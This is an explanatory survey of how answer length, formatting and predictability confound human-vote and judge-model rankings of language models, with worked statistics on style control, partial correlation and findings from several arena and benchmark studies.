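| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
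| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the longest answers and lost first place when the regression included length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and it rose four places when the regression controlled only for formatting. It lost that gain when the regression also included the other two features.

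Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell to seventh place with the loading-time control alone but only to third with all three controls. Long answers take longer to load, so without a control for length, the estimated effect of loading time probably included the effect of length, as the estimated effect of lists did in LMSYS's regression. The loading-time control then lowered slow models more than it should have.

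Controlling for loading time may also remove the effect of some votes that slow answers won by being better. A model that works through a problem before answering takes longer and may answer better as a result. Scale AI found that thinking helped Claude models on harder prompts, though not much on easier ones.

### Style control for judge models

The same regression works on a judge model's verdicts. Li and colleagues added it to Arena-Hard but used the number of headings, bold passages and lists per token instead of the count. Across models, the Pearson correlation between score and average answer length fell from 0.364 to 0.193, and the Spearman correlation from 0.125 to −0.025. They also simulated a judge that always chose the longer answer. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.397 with the original Arena-Hard scores and 0.231 with the adjusted ones.

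A correlation of zero isn't necessarily the right target, because better models may write longer answers for good reasons. A more direct test is whether a developer can raise a model's score by changing its instructions. Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B four different instructions.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Original score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
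| Explain with as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Never use Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the original score by nine points but lowered the adjusted score by two. None of the four instructions raised the adjusted score of that model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li and colleagues conclude that a developer can't game the adjusted score through length or Markdown, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four instructions and three models.

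The adjustment may have overcorrected for the Markdown instruction, which hardly changed Llama's average length or original score but lowered its adjusted score by about seven points. The instruction may instead have made the content worse, with the judge's preference for formatting hiding this in the original score. If the adjustment did overcorrect, the judge did not reward so much extra formatting, but the regression still subtracted a reward for it because it assumes that each increase in formatting has the same average effect for every model.

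Style control also brought Arena-Hard closer to the human ranking, as long as it was applied to both. The comparison covered 20 models and used votes on hard English prompts. The pair counts are calculated from Kendall's correlation, assuming no ties.

| Arena-Hard | Human ranking | Kendall correlation | Wrong pairs out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Unadjusted | 0.874 | 12 |
| Unadjusted | Style-controlled | 0.853 | 14 |
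| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 0.937 | 6 |

The judge and the voters therefore seem to agree more after the adjustment for length and formatting than before it. They may reward length and formatting to different degrees, so removing both effects would remove a source of disagreement. Anyone checking a proxy should find out which human ranking it was compared with, since Arena's default is now the adjusted one.

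### One feature or all of them?

In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another and tested which features to control for. They report correlations with Arena's style-controlled ranking for general questions from MT-Bench and for three kinds of mathematics.

| Controlled feature | MT-Bench | Algebra | Probability | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
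| Headings | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Lists | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| Bold | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| All four | 0.932 | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.924 |

In Yin and colleagues' figures, controlling all four features was best only for probability, by 0.001, and worst for algebra and geometry, although they write that it works better on every kind of question. On MT-Bench, controlling length alone did as well as controlling all four, which fits LMSYS's finding that length matters most. For mathematics the choice made little difference, perhaps because the judges paid more attention to whether the answers were right. The comparison has no row without style control, so it can't show whether style control helped.

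### Choices that change the adjusted ratings

LMSYS divides each difference between two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, because the same difference can matter more in short answers. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens have one of 0.02. AlpacaEval's tanh formula and Scale AI's raw differences treat the two pairs alike. In Scale AI's votes, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, but 2,000 extra tokens probably matter less when both answers are very long.

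Relative differences work less well for small counts. An answer with one heading and an answer with twelve both have a relative difference of 1 from an answer with none, so the regression treats them the same. Counts also mix formatting with length. An answer with four headings in 600 tokens has twice as many headings as one with two in 300, but the same number per token. If the regression used headings per token instead of counts, the length term would capture the whole difference between these two answers.

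The terms are also additive, so a given difference in style always adds the same amount to $u$, even though headings may help in a long report and look out of place in a reply to "thanks". Arena fits a single length coefficient, which averages over all such cases and all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each model. A shared coefficient is easier to estimate, but it corrects too much for models whose extra length won them few votes and too little for those whose extra length won them many.

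An additive model also can't represent the effect of similarity. The extra decisiveness that Bakshi and colleagues found in votes between related models tracks how similar the models' answers are in wording and formatting. But two answers with identical formatting add nothing to the style terms, so formatting doesn't change the regression's prediction for them.

The regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. If a model opens every answer by praising the question and voters like that, the advantage stays in its rating, because none of the four features measures praise. The regression can also remove real quality along with length. LMSYS's example is a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure the effects of length and Markdown directly, because votes on answers that models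 happened to write can't separate those effects from quality.

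## How can one tell whether a predictability score measures more than length and style?

Style control adjusts the human ranking but not the proxy, so a surprise score can still depend on how long the answers are. Because voters usually prefer the longer of two answers, a score that only counted tokens would agree fairly well with many human rankings. A researcher who finds that models with predictable answers rank high therefore has to work out how much of that agreement would have come from length alone.

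### How length gets into a likelihood score

For a text with $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes, researchers use three versions of the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}}{T}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{byte}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}}{B}$$

A text's total log-probability falls with nearly every added token, and dividing by the number of tokens or bytes corrects for that. But the average can then favour long texts, because the first tokens are usually the hardest to predict and make up a smaller share of a long text.

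In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) calculated total log-likelihood and two averages, one of them per token, for HellaSwag, a test where a model picks the right ending of a short passage from four options. Total log-likelihood fell as the endings got longer, while both averages rose. Choosing by per-token average, Llama 3.2 1B picked the correct ending 72% of the time when it was the longest of the four and 59% of the time when it wasn't.

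Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into the same problem with their very short stories. One of OLMo-2's stories was the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of nearly 500. It is an ordinary word, but the reader model had no context for predicting what kind of text was coming, and there were hardly any later tokens to bring the average down.

Suppose every token in a text adds 2 nats of surprise and the opening adds another 12 in total. A text of $n$ tokens then has a surprise score of $2 + 12/n$, which is 3.20 for ten tokens, 2.12 for 100 and 2.02 for 500. The ten-token text scores 1.08 nats per token higher than the 100-token one, although the two are equally predictable after the opening. In the study by Nik Khah and Bahreini, the stories in each pair read by OLMo-2's judges differed by only 0.40 on average.

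They fixed the problem by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging the surprise over only the story's tokens. A reader model should assign "Silence" a higher probability when it follows a request for a story about the last phone call ever made. Before rescoring the stories, they wrote down which results they expected to hold, and those results did. Recording these expectations first matters because a researcher who can choose a scoring method after seeing the results can pick the one with the more appealing results.

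Adding the prompt doesn't remove every effect of length. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that the average log-probability of a token rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, though this rise must level off because a log-probability can't exceed zero. The first tokens were also unusually easy to predict, because models had learned stock openings such as "Let's approach this step by step". The opening of a chatbot's answer may therefore be easier to predict than that of a short story.

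In models with chat training, long answers can be less predictable per token than short ones. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) had three base models and their fine-tuned versions write 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on each of four tasks. For each prompt, they correlated the length of the answers with their entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty per token of the model that wrote them. The correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task for the base models, so longer answers were more predictable, but it was positive in nine of the 12 for the fine-tuned models. It changed most for Qwen3-8B on coding, from −0.41 to 0.61.

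The entropy rate measures the writing model's own uncertainty, so an outside reader model might give different results. But the sign of the relation between length and surprise varies between models and tasks, so a length correction that works for one set of answers could make another set worse. A researcher therefore has to measure that relation in the answers under study.

### Partial correlation

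Once the relation to length is known, partial correlation removes the linear effect of length from both the proxy and the human ratings and correlates what is left. It needs only three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{PH \cdot L} = \frac{r_{PH} - r_{PL}\, r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PL}^2)(1 - r_{HL}^2)}}$$

Here $P$ is the proxy, $H$ the human rating and $L$ the answer length. Suppose that predictability, the surprise score with its sign reversed, has a correlation of 0.70 with the ratings and 0.80 with length, and that length has a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings. Then

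$$r_{PH \cdot L} = \frac{0.70 - 0.80 \times 0.78}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.80^2)(1 - 0.78^2)}} = \frac{0.076}{0.375} \approx 0.20$$

The product in the numerator, 0.624, is the correlation the proxy and the ratings would have if length were all that connected them. The observed 0.70 is only slightly higher, so most of the apparently strong correlation disappears after controlling for length. The partial correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the raw correlation. It would be 0.07 if the raw correlation were 0.65 instead of 0.70, and 0.34 if it were 0.75.

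Controlling for length can also raise a correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small GPT-2 model write 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people and two locally run judge models graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Judge–length | Human–length | Judge–human, raw | Judge–human, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.275 | 0.265 |
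| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.108 | 0.159 | 0.340 | 0.364 |

People graded longer answers slightly higher, while Qwen graded them slightly lower, so removing the effect of length increased the measured agreement between them. The change was small because length had little to do with anyone's grades, as expected when the median answer is only 77 characters long. Since one model wrote all 300 answers, the result applies to grading single answers and can't show whether length affects a ranking of models.

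The same formula can adjust for confounds other than length. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), models with lower entropy got higher reliability ratings from a judge model, with a correlation of −0.73. But larger models also had lower entropy. The correlation between entropy and results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was −0.29 after adjusting for size (p = 0.48). The study covered eight models, too few to separate the effect of entropy from the effect of size.

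### Can the score beat a word count?

A simpler check is to rank the models by answer length alone and see how well that ranking predicts human ratings. If a proxy that needs a reader model does no better than a word count, there is little reason to use it. *NEX* (2026), which ranks models without using correct answers, compares its scores with the number of tokens in a response and with the average log-probability per token.

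Simply picking the longer output can be a very accurate baseline. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated excellent, good and intermediate outputs for 30 tasks, and in every task the better outputs were longer on average. Picking the longer output of a pair identified the one meant to be better 99.3% of the time, while human preferences did so only 66.9% of the time. On these pairs, any score that rises with length would look more accurate than people.

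*JudgmentBench* also had returning annotators judge pairs again after their lengths were changed so that the longer text became the shorter one. Even this experiment couldn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for better content, because changing a text's length also changes its content.

A regression can show how much a score improves on predictions from length alone. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) used this approach for models' ratings of their own performance. It fitted one regression that predicted whether answers were correct from length alone and another that also included the self-rating, then measured how much the fit improved. Every kind of self-rating still helped to predict correctness, so length alone didn't explain the results.

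### Ten models in RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* reports a length baseline for a whole ranking. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same base model from NVIDIA into a chat assistant. Visitors to an arena compared the ten assistants, and their 795 votes produced the ratings. Because the base model was the same, differences in size or original training data can't explain the ratings.

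The researchers also ran 20 benchmarks. For 12 of them, they calculated how far each agent's model had moved from the base model's score towards the score of NVIDIA's own chat version. For example, if the base model scored 20, NVIDIA's version 60 and the agent's model 50, the agent's model had covered 75% of the distance. A model's benchmark progress is the median of its 12 percentages.

Benchmark progress, a summary of 12 benchmarks, had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. The median character count of a model's answers predicted the ranking at least as well, with a correlation of 0.78. Length also predicted individual votes, with the longer answer winning 72% of decisive ones. That share ranged from 57% when the two answers were close in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

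Length and benchmark progress each had a correlation of 0.72 with the style-controlled ratings. Length can still predict these ratings because the regression removes only the average advantage that a longer answer had in a battle, and the models that usually wrote the shortest answers may also have been the worst. The model that the DeepSeek agent trained had a median answer of 473 characters and came last in both versions of the ranking, although style control raised its rating by 91 points. The regression may also have removed too little of the effect of length, since its length coefficient was estimated at 0.169 but could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.37.

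Comparing a proxy with style-controlled ratings is still useful, because a sharp drop in its correlation would show that it was mostly predicting the votes that the regression attributes to presentation. A correlation that stays high doesn't rule out length as the cause, since length alone has a correlation of 0.72 with these ratings. The proxy therefore has to be compared with the length baseline on the ranking both with and without style control.

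WildBench, in which a judge model rates chat answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with the unadjusted ratings. That is high enough to rule out length as the whole explanation, even without knowing how closely WildBench scores follow length. When a proxy's correlation with the ratings is higher than length's, the partial correlation can't fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{PH}^2 - r_{HL}^2}{1 - r_{HL}^2}}$$

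WildBench's partial correlation with human rankings, controlling for length, is at least 0.87. Benchmark progress has no such minimum because its correlation with human rankings (0.73) is lower than length's (0.78). Its partial correlation would be 0.63 if its correlation with length were 0.5, and about zero if that correlation were 0.94.

A sample of ten models is enough to detect only large differences. A correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and the correlations for benchmark progress, length and WildBench all do. But the 95% interval is roughly 0.19 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.73, and 0.30 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.78, so the study can't show which of those two predictors is better. The interval for WildBench is about 0.80 to 0.99.

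The hypothetical predictability score with a raw correlation of 0.70 would also pass the 0.65 test. But its partial correlation of 0.20 would have an interval from about −0.53 to 0.76. A proxy this closely correlated with length would need a raw correlation of about 0.87 to be distinguishable from chance after the adjustment.

### Comparing answers from the same model

A correlation across models can reflect anything that differs between them, such as how thoroughly their developers trained them. Comparing answers from the same model removes such differences. If voters respond to predictability itself, a model should win more often when its answer is more predictable than usual for that model.

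*What Wins a Vote?* separates these two kinds of pattern for formatting, length and vocabulary, using about 137,000 decisive French votes on 116 models. To do the same for predictability, one could add the surprise scores $s$ to the regression that Arena uses for style control:

$$u = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k} \gamma_k d_k + \delta\,(s_B - s_A)$$

The ratings $\beta$ account for whatever makes one model better than another across all its battles, and the $\gamma$ terms account for length and formatting. The predictability coefficient $\delta$ is therefore estimated from how predictability varies from battle to battle. If $\delta$ were 0.5, an answer 0.2 nats per token more predictable than an otherwise equal one would win 52.5% of the time.

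If $\delta$ were zero, predictability could still rank today's models correctly, for example because the same training improves both predictability and human preference. The ranking would then stay correct only while developers kept training their models that way.

This test requires a record of the exact answers each voter saw. The arena run by Roongta and colleagues didn't keep this record for its older votes, so nobody can link those votes to features of particular answers.

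Following a model through further training is a looser version of the same idea. In a second stage of *RSI Arena*, the agents received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve the models. Length can't account for all of the results. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 style-controlled points relative to NVIDIA's version, while its median answer stayed at about 325 tokens. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra shortened its answers from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place. DeepSeek's gained 172 points as its answers grew from 61 tokens to 508.

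Benchmark progress tracked changes in human ratings poorly, with a correlation of −0.19 across the ten models. Most benchmark results had hardly changed, so there was little variation to correlate, and ten models are again too few to rule out a moderate positive relation. Still, a score that ranks ten finished models well may not help in deciding whether the latest version of one of them is better.

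Franca and Tong found that perplexity can improve while generated text becomes less like human writing. They varied the number of refinement steps in two text generators, CoBit-M and ELF-B. With more steps, both reached a lower perplexity than real human text, but a measure of distance from real text got steadily worse. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and ELF-B's became more repetitive.

### Would the result hold for other models?

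Reporting only the best of many reader models, length adjustments or prompt sets makes a proxy look better than it is. The remedy is to make these choices on some models and test them on others, as ANCHOR does when it predicts the rating of a held-out model. Holding out whole families is safer, because two versions of Claude or Qwen may share traits that the score has been fitted to.

If none of the 20 benchmarks in *RSI Arena* were related to the human ratings or to each other, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one had a correlation above 0.65 with the ratings. WildBench's correlation of 0.95 is far too high to explain by chance, but it was the highest of the 20, so it may be somewhat lower on the next ten models.

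Resampling shows how much a correlation depends on which models were in the study. In a study of ten models, the researcher draws ten at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the correlation, and does this thousands of times. An average draw leaves out three or four models. If the correlation falls sharply whenever one particular model is missing, it depends on that model.

Many studies resample answers or battles instead of models. Tiwari resampled the 300 answers, and *RSI Arena* resampled battles to get the intervals for its ratings. Those intervals show how results might change with other answers or votes for the same models. They can be very narrow even when the correlation across models is almost unknown, and collecting more votes doesn't make that correlation more certain. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.20 with 80% probability would take about 190 models, while 30 would be enough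 for one of 0.50.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study seems to have ranked chat models by the predictability of their own answers and compared that ranking with style-controlled arena ratings. Two studies come close, and both control for length by making all texts equally long.

Franca and Tong compared text generators using texts of equal length, so length can't explain the correlation of 0.66 between low perplexity and human ratings. But the generators weren't answering questions, and formatting played little part because people read only the opening words of each text.

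The other study ranks chat models but has no human votes. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, up to eight times each. A model's score is the average surprise of its answers, measured against all the other models' answers instead of a reader model's probabilities. Nearly every model named an oak when asked for a tree, so "oak" gets a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most predictable model, at 1.00 bits per answer, and Phi-4 was the least, at 5.30. Each extra bit means the other models were half as likely to give such answers.

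An early trial measured how much models' free-form answers differed. The model ernie-4.5 appeared to have the most unusual content, but the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. Parikh therefore limited the answers to one word, which put ernie-4.5 in the more predictable half. The ranking changed little when Parikh scored each model without its related models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.993 between the two versions.

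When Parikh dropped the one-word limit and looked only at which answer each reply settled on, the models' scores correlated at 0.58 with their one-word scores. Predictability in one-word answers is therefore only a moderate guide to predictability in ordinary replies, even when wording and length are ignored.

The most predictable models in the census were mostly heavily trained assistants from the major companies, and the least predictable included many lightly trained ones. Predictable models may well rank higher in arena ratings even if length plays no part, but that wouldn't show that voters like predictable answers, because thorough training could cause both the predictability and the higher ratings. Settings also affect the score. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. If reasoning also wins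 votes, it is another confound that neither length control nor style control would remove.

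## Do the controls make a ranking more valid?

Style control improves a ranking if voters choose long, tidy answers regardless of content, but makes it worse if good answers are usually fuller and better organised than bad ones.

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. The coefficient that a regression gives to length is a sum,

$$\gamma = b + c$$

where $b$ is the direct pull that one unit of extra length has on voters when the content is the same, and $c$ is the value of the extra content that usually comes with that length. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 rating points, and A's answers are on average one unit longer. Arena's length coefficient in 2024 was worth 43 points, so the control would cut A's lead to 17. That is right if all 43 points are direct pull. If only 10 are, A's fair lead is 50. If voters dislike padding, so that $b$ is −10 and $c$ is 53, the fair lead is 70,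 and the control has moved the ratings in the wrong direction. The votes reveal only the sum, so estimating $b$ takes answers that differ in length but not in content.

### A French arena with and without the control

The largest public test of how controls affect a ranking comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Its visitors are unpaid, can ask anything and need no account, and schools and universities use it widely. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe its leaderboard as a record of user preferences, not of performance on particular tasks.

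*What Wins a Vote?*, from September 2026, analyses 137,293 French votes from this arena, covering 116 models and excluding ties. Because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, the researchers measured only the text on the screen when the visitor voted. They added 13 features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, covering formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, and used the 127,092 battles that had every measurement.

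Bold passages and varied vocabulary were clearly linked to winning however the researchers set up the model. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold passages had 11.0% higher odds of winning, worth about 18 rating points. The same lead in vocabulary variety went with 16.8% higher odds, or about 27 points. Variety was measured as the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, so it hardly depends on length. The same lead in length went with 8.3% higher odds, or 14 points, and lists had no clear effect of their own.

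The estimated effect of bold shrinks as the statistical model controls for more. On the same votes, it was 20.4% when the researchers included only formatting, and 29.1% when they included all 13 features but did not account for which language model wrote each answer, so much of the raw pattern comes from differences between language models. Bold raised the odds by 15.8% when visitors voted after one question but by only 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Visitors may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's answers, but they also choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

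Controlling for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The arena's live leaderboard, which controls for length and formatting by default, showed similar shifts in July 2026. Turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Those moves look like corrections to anyone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model. Other results are harder to see as corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model from the same family, stayed fourth.

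The researchers therefore compared the rankings with outside measures. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the unadjusted ranking, the ranking with formatting controlled, and the ranking with all 13 features controlled. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and the six rows below it are individual benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The last four rows are rankings from LMArena.

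| Compared with | Models | Unadjusted | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |
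| LMArena, all languages | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| LMArena, all languages, style-controlled | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |
| LMArena, French | 40 | 0.779 | 0.796 | 0.698 |
| LMArena, French, style-controlled | 40 | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.693 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks and slightly raised it with all four LMArena rankings, but the 95% interval for each change includes zero. The benchmarks share many of the same models, so a few models that moved the wrong way could have caused all seven drops. This makes the drops weaker evidence than seven independent changes, which would all go the same way only 1.6% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

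The Epoch index result still makes a large improvement unlikely, at least for the 38 models in that comparison, because the interval for the change runs from −0.079 to 0.054. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium are not among those models, so we can't use the index to check whether the largest moves on the live leaderboard were right.

Controlling for all 13 features did worse than controlling for formatting alone in nine of the eleven comparisons, possibly because varied vocabulary partly reflects content. An answer that names specific drugs, places or functions uses more different words than a general one. The researchers therefore avoid calling the measure "richness", but the effect was still 13.3% after they left out capitalised words as a rough way of excluding names.

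The researchers also ran checks within the arena's own data, but these could not separate the two explanations. Models that format more have higher unadjusted ratings (correlation 0.60), which would happen if formatting won models undeserved votes, but also if better models wrote better-organised answers. The ratings of the models that formatted most also fell most under the control (correlation −0.98), but this shows only that the regression worked as intended.

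*What Wins a Vote?* therefore recommends publishing both rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its place depends on measured presentation, but not which position is right. An arena that publishes only the adjusted ranking has in effect decided that length and formatting shouldn't count, and readers can't see how much that decision affects the ranking. The paper also recommends that arenas randomly vary the formatting of identical content, which would measure $b$ directly.

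### Two answers from the same model

A partial substitute for that experiment is to compare two answers that one model gave to the same message. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's first message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from a single model. The first turns supplied 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

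In the first turn, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.84 points between two answers from the same model. The first estimate already adjusts for which model wrote each answer, so a general tendency for better models to write more can't explain the difference. But a model may know more than its rivals about a particular question and write more for that reason. Two answers from one model differ much less in this way, so the smaller figure should contain less of $c$. This suggests that much of the usual length effect reflects content.

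The two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Two answers from one model usually differ less in length, so if the researchers rescaled length for the later turns, a standard deviation there represents fewer words. People may also care less about length later in a conversation, and the French votes are slight evidence of this. Even two answers from the same model can differ in content, so 1.84 isn't purely a measure of the direct effect of length.

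Asking people for their reasons doesn't show whether longer answers contain more facts or only look as if they do. In PRISM, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and length was more closely linked to that perception than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Participants also gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. These differences would be surprising if the preference for length were only a bias that all raters shared.

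### Editing the answer and keeping the content

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to holding content fixed. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made similar pairs for four other features: lists and other structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was preferred.

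People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs that produced a clear majority. With so few pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%, but that whole range is below half. Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. So for length without new content, $b$ appears to be negative among people and positive in the reward models. This agrees with the experiment by Hu and colleagues in which a judge model marked down an answer pasted three times in a row.

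The result may exaggerate how much people dislike length. In one example from the paper, a plain ten-word sentence about exercise becomes a 41-word sentence about "muscular fortification" and cortisol. Readers may have disliked the prose more than its length. The rewrite also added details, so the two versions differed slightly in content. Participants had to justify each choice in writing, whereas an arena visitor who skims two answers may be more easily impressed by a long one.

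Structure gave the opposite result. People chose the more structured version about as often as the reward models did (89.5% of the time). Arena's 2024 regression suggested nearly the reverse, because length had a far larger effect than lists. The units differ, since a battle between two answers with slightly different numbers of lists is a much weaker contrast than prose against an outline. Still, if the experiment is a good guide, length control mostly removes votes that answers earned with content, while the votes that lists win through layout reflect real preferences.

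If people prefer the same facts in a list, they may be falling for a superficial trick, or the list may be easier to use. Someone following a recipe, for example, is probably better served by numbered steps. Even if a perfect experiment measured how much formatting directly affects preferences, whoever publishes the ranking would still have to decide whether ease of reading counts as quality.

### How much accuracy is a longer answer worth?

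If voters cared about presentation and hardly noticed mistakes, an unadjusted ranking would measure little besides taste. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much voters valued presentation and accuracy, using about 128,000 English battles on Arena from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A judge model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. The researchers then modeled votes as a function of the accuracy score, 13 presentation features and the identity of the model that wrote the answer.

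The table gives predicted win rates for an average voter when the two answers are alike in every other respect.

| Answer | Rival | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | Ordinary length | 60% |
| Contains a table | No table | 54% |

Voters penalize bad mistakes heavily but small ones much less. One standard deviation of extra length probably means about three times as many tokens, judging by the spread of lengths in the data. Under the published coefficients, an answer that scored 7 and was one standard deviation longer than a perfect answer would beat it about 52% of the time. An answer that scored 3 would have to be more than three standard deviations longer to win half the time against a perfect one.

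Length and style are most likely to distort a ranking when the models are close in quality. About two thirds of the answers scored 8 or more, and among such answers a difference in length can easily outweigh a difference in accuracy. If one model is reliable and the other is often badly wrong, the reliable one should rank higher with or without a control.

The estimate for length partly reflects completeness as well as the direct effect of length, because the accuracy score doesn't cover completeness. A correct one-line answer can score 10 while leaving out most of what the user needed. Accuracy may also matter more to voters than the table suggests, because the judge makes errors. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put answers in the same broad band of accuracy as the first 81% of the time, but the two judges agreed on which answer was more accurate, or that the answers were equally accurate,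 in only 58% of battles.

Fradkin and colleagues also found a sign that controls can remove the effect of capability from a ranking. Models with higher benchmark scores win more votes, but in a simpler version of their analysis, controlling for features of the answers cut this advantage by about half. Capable models seem to earn part of their lead through the accuracy and layout of their answers, and a regression that holds these equal removes that part. The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from layout alone.

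### Can comparisons recover accuracy despite the biases?

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, compared rankings from pairwise comparisons with rankings by accuracy on five benchmarks with known right answers. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test advanced knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard tests mixed reasoning, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that most models get wrong. The researchers removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers and could differ in style. A judge model then saw two answers, without seeing the correct answer, and chose the one it was more confident was right.

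With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Bradley-Terry ranking put only 6% to 9% of pairs in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. Neither controlling for length, headings, bold type and lists nor controlling for a preference for the judge's own model family changed this much. The controls helped a little on MMLU-Pro.

That is surprising, because both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of the comparisons. The judge couldn't use correctness to decide those, which left more room for style to distort the ranking. Even so, the more accurate model still tended to win them. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only those comparisons, the average Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all the comparisons.

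They traced part of this to what they call echo, in which a model finishes its answer and then repeats itself or invents new questions. Weak models do this far more often. On BIG-Bench Hard, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. To test whether echo directly affected verdicts, they took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added it to one answer at a time. The judge, now OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time before the change, 29% when echo was added to A, and 81% when it was added to B.

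When exactly one of the two answers was correct, adding echo produced a shift of 7 percentage points instead of 52, although with 108 such pairs the shift could have been as large as 21. The judge therefore seems to have used echo mainly to break ties, and this improved the ranking because echo is more common in weak models. A control for echo would have removed useful information. Echo also makes an answer longer, so here extra length was a sign of a worse model.

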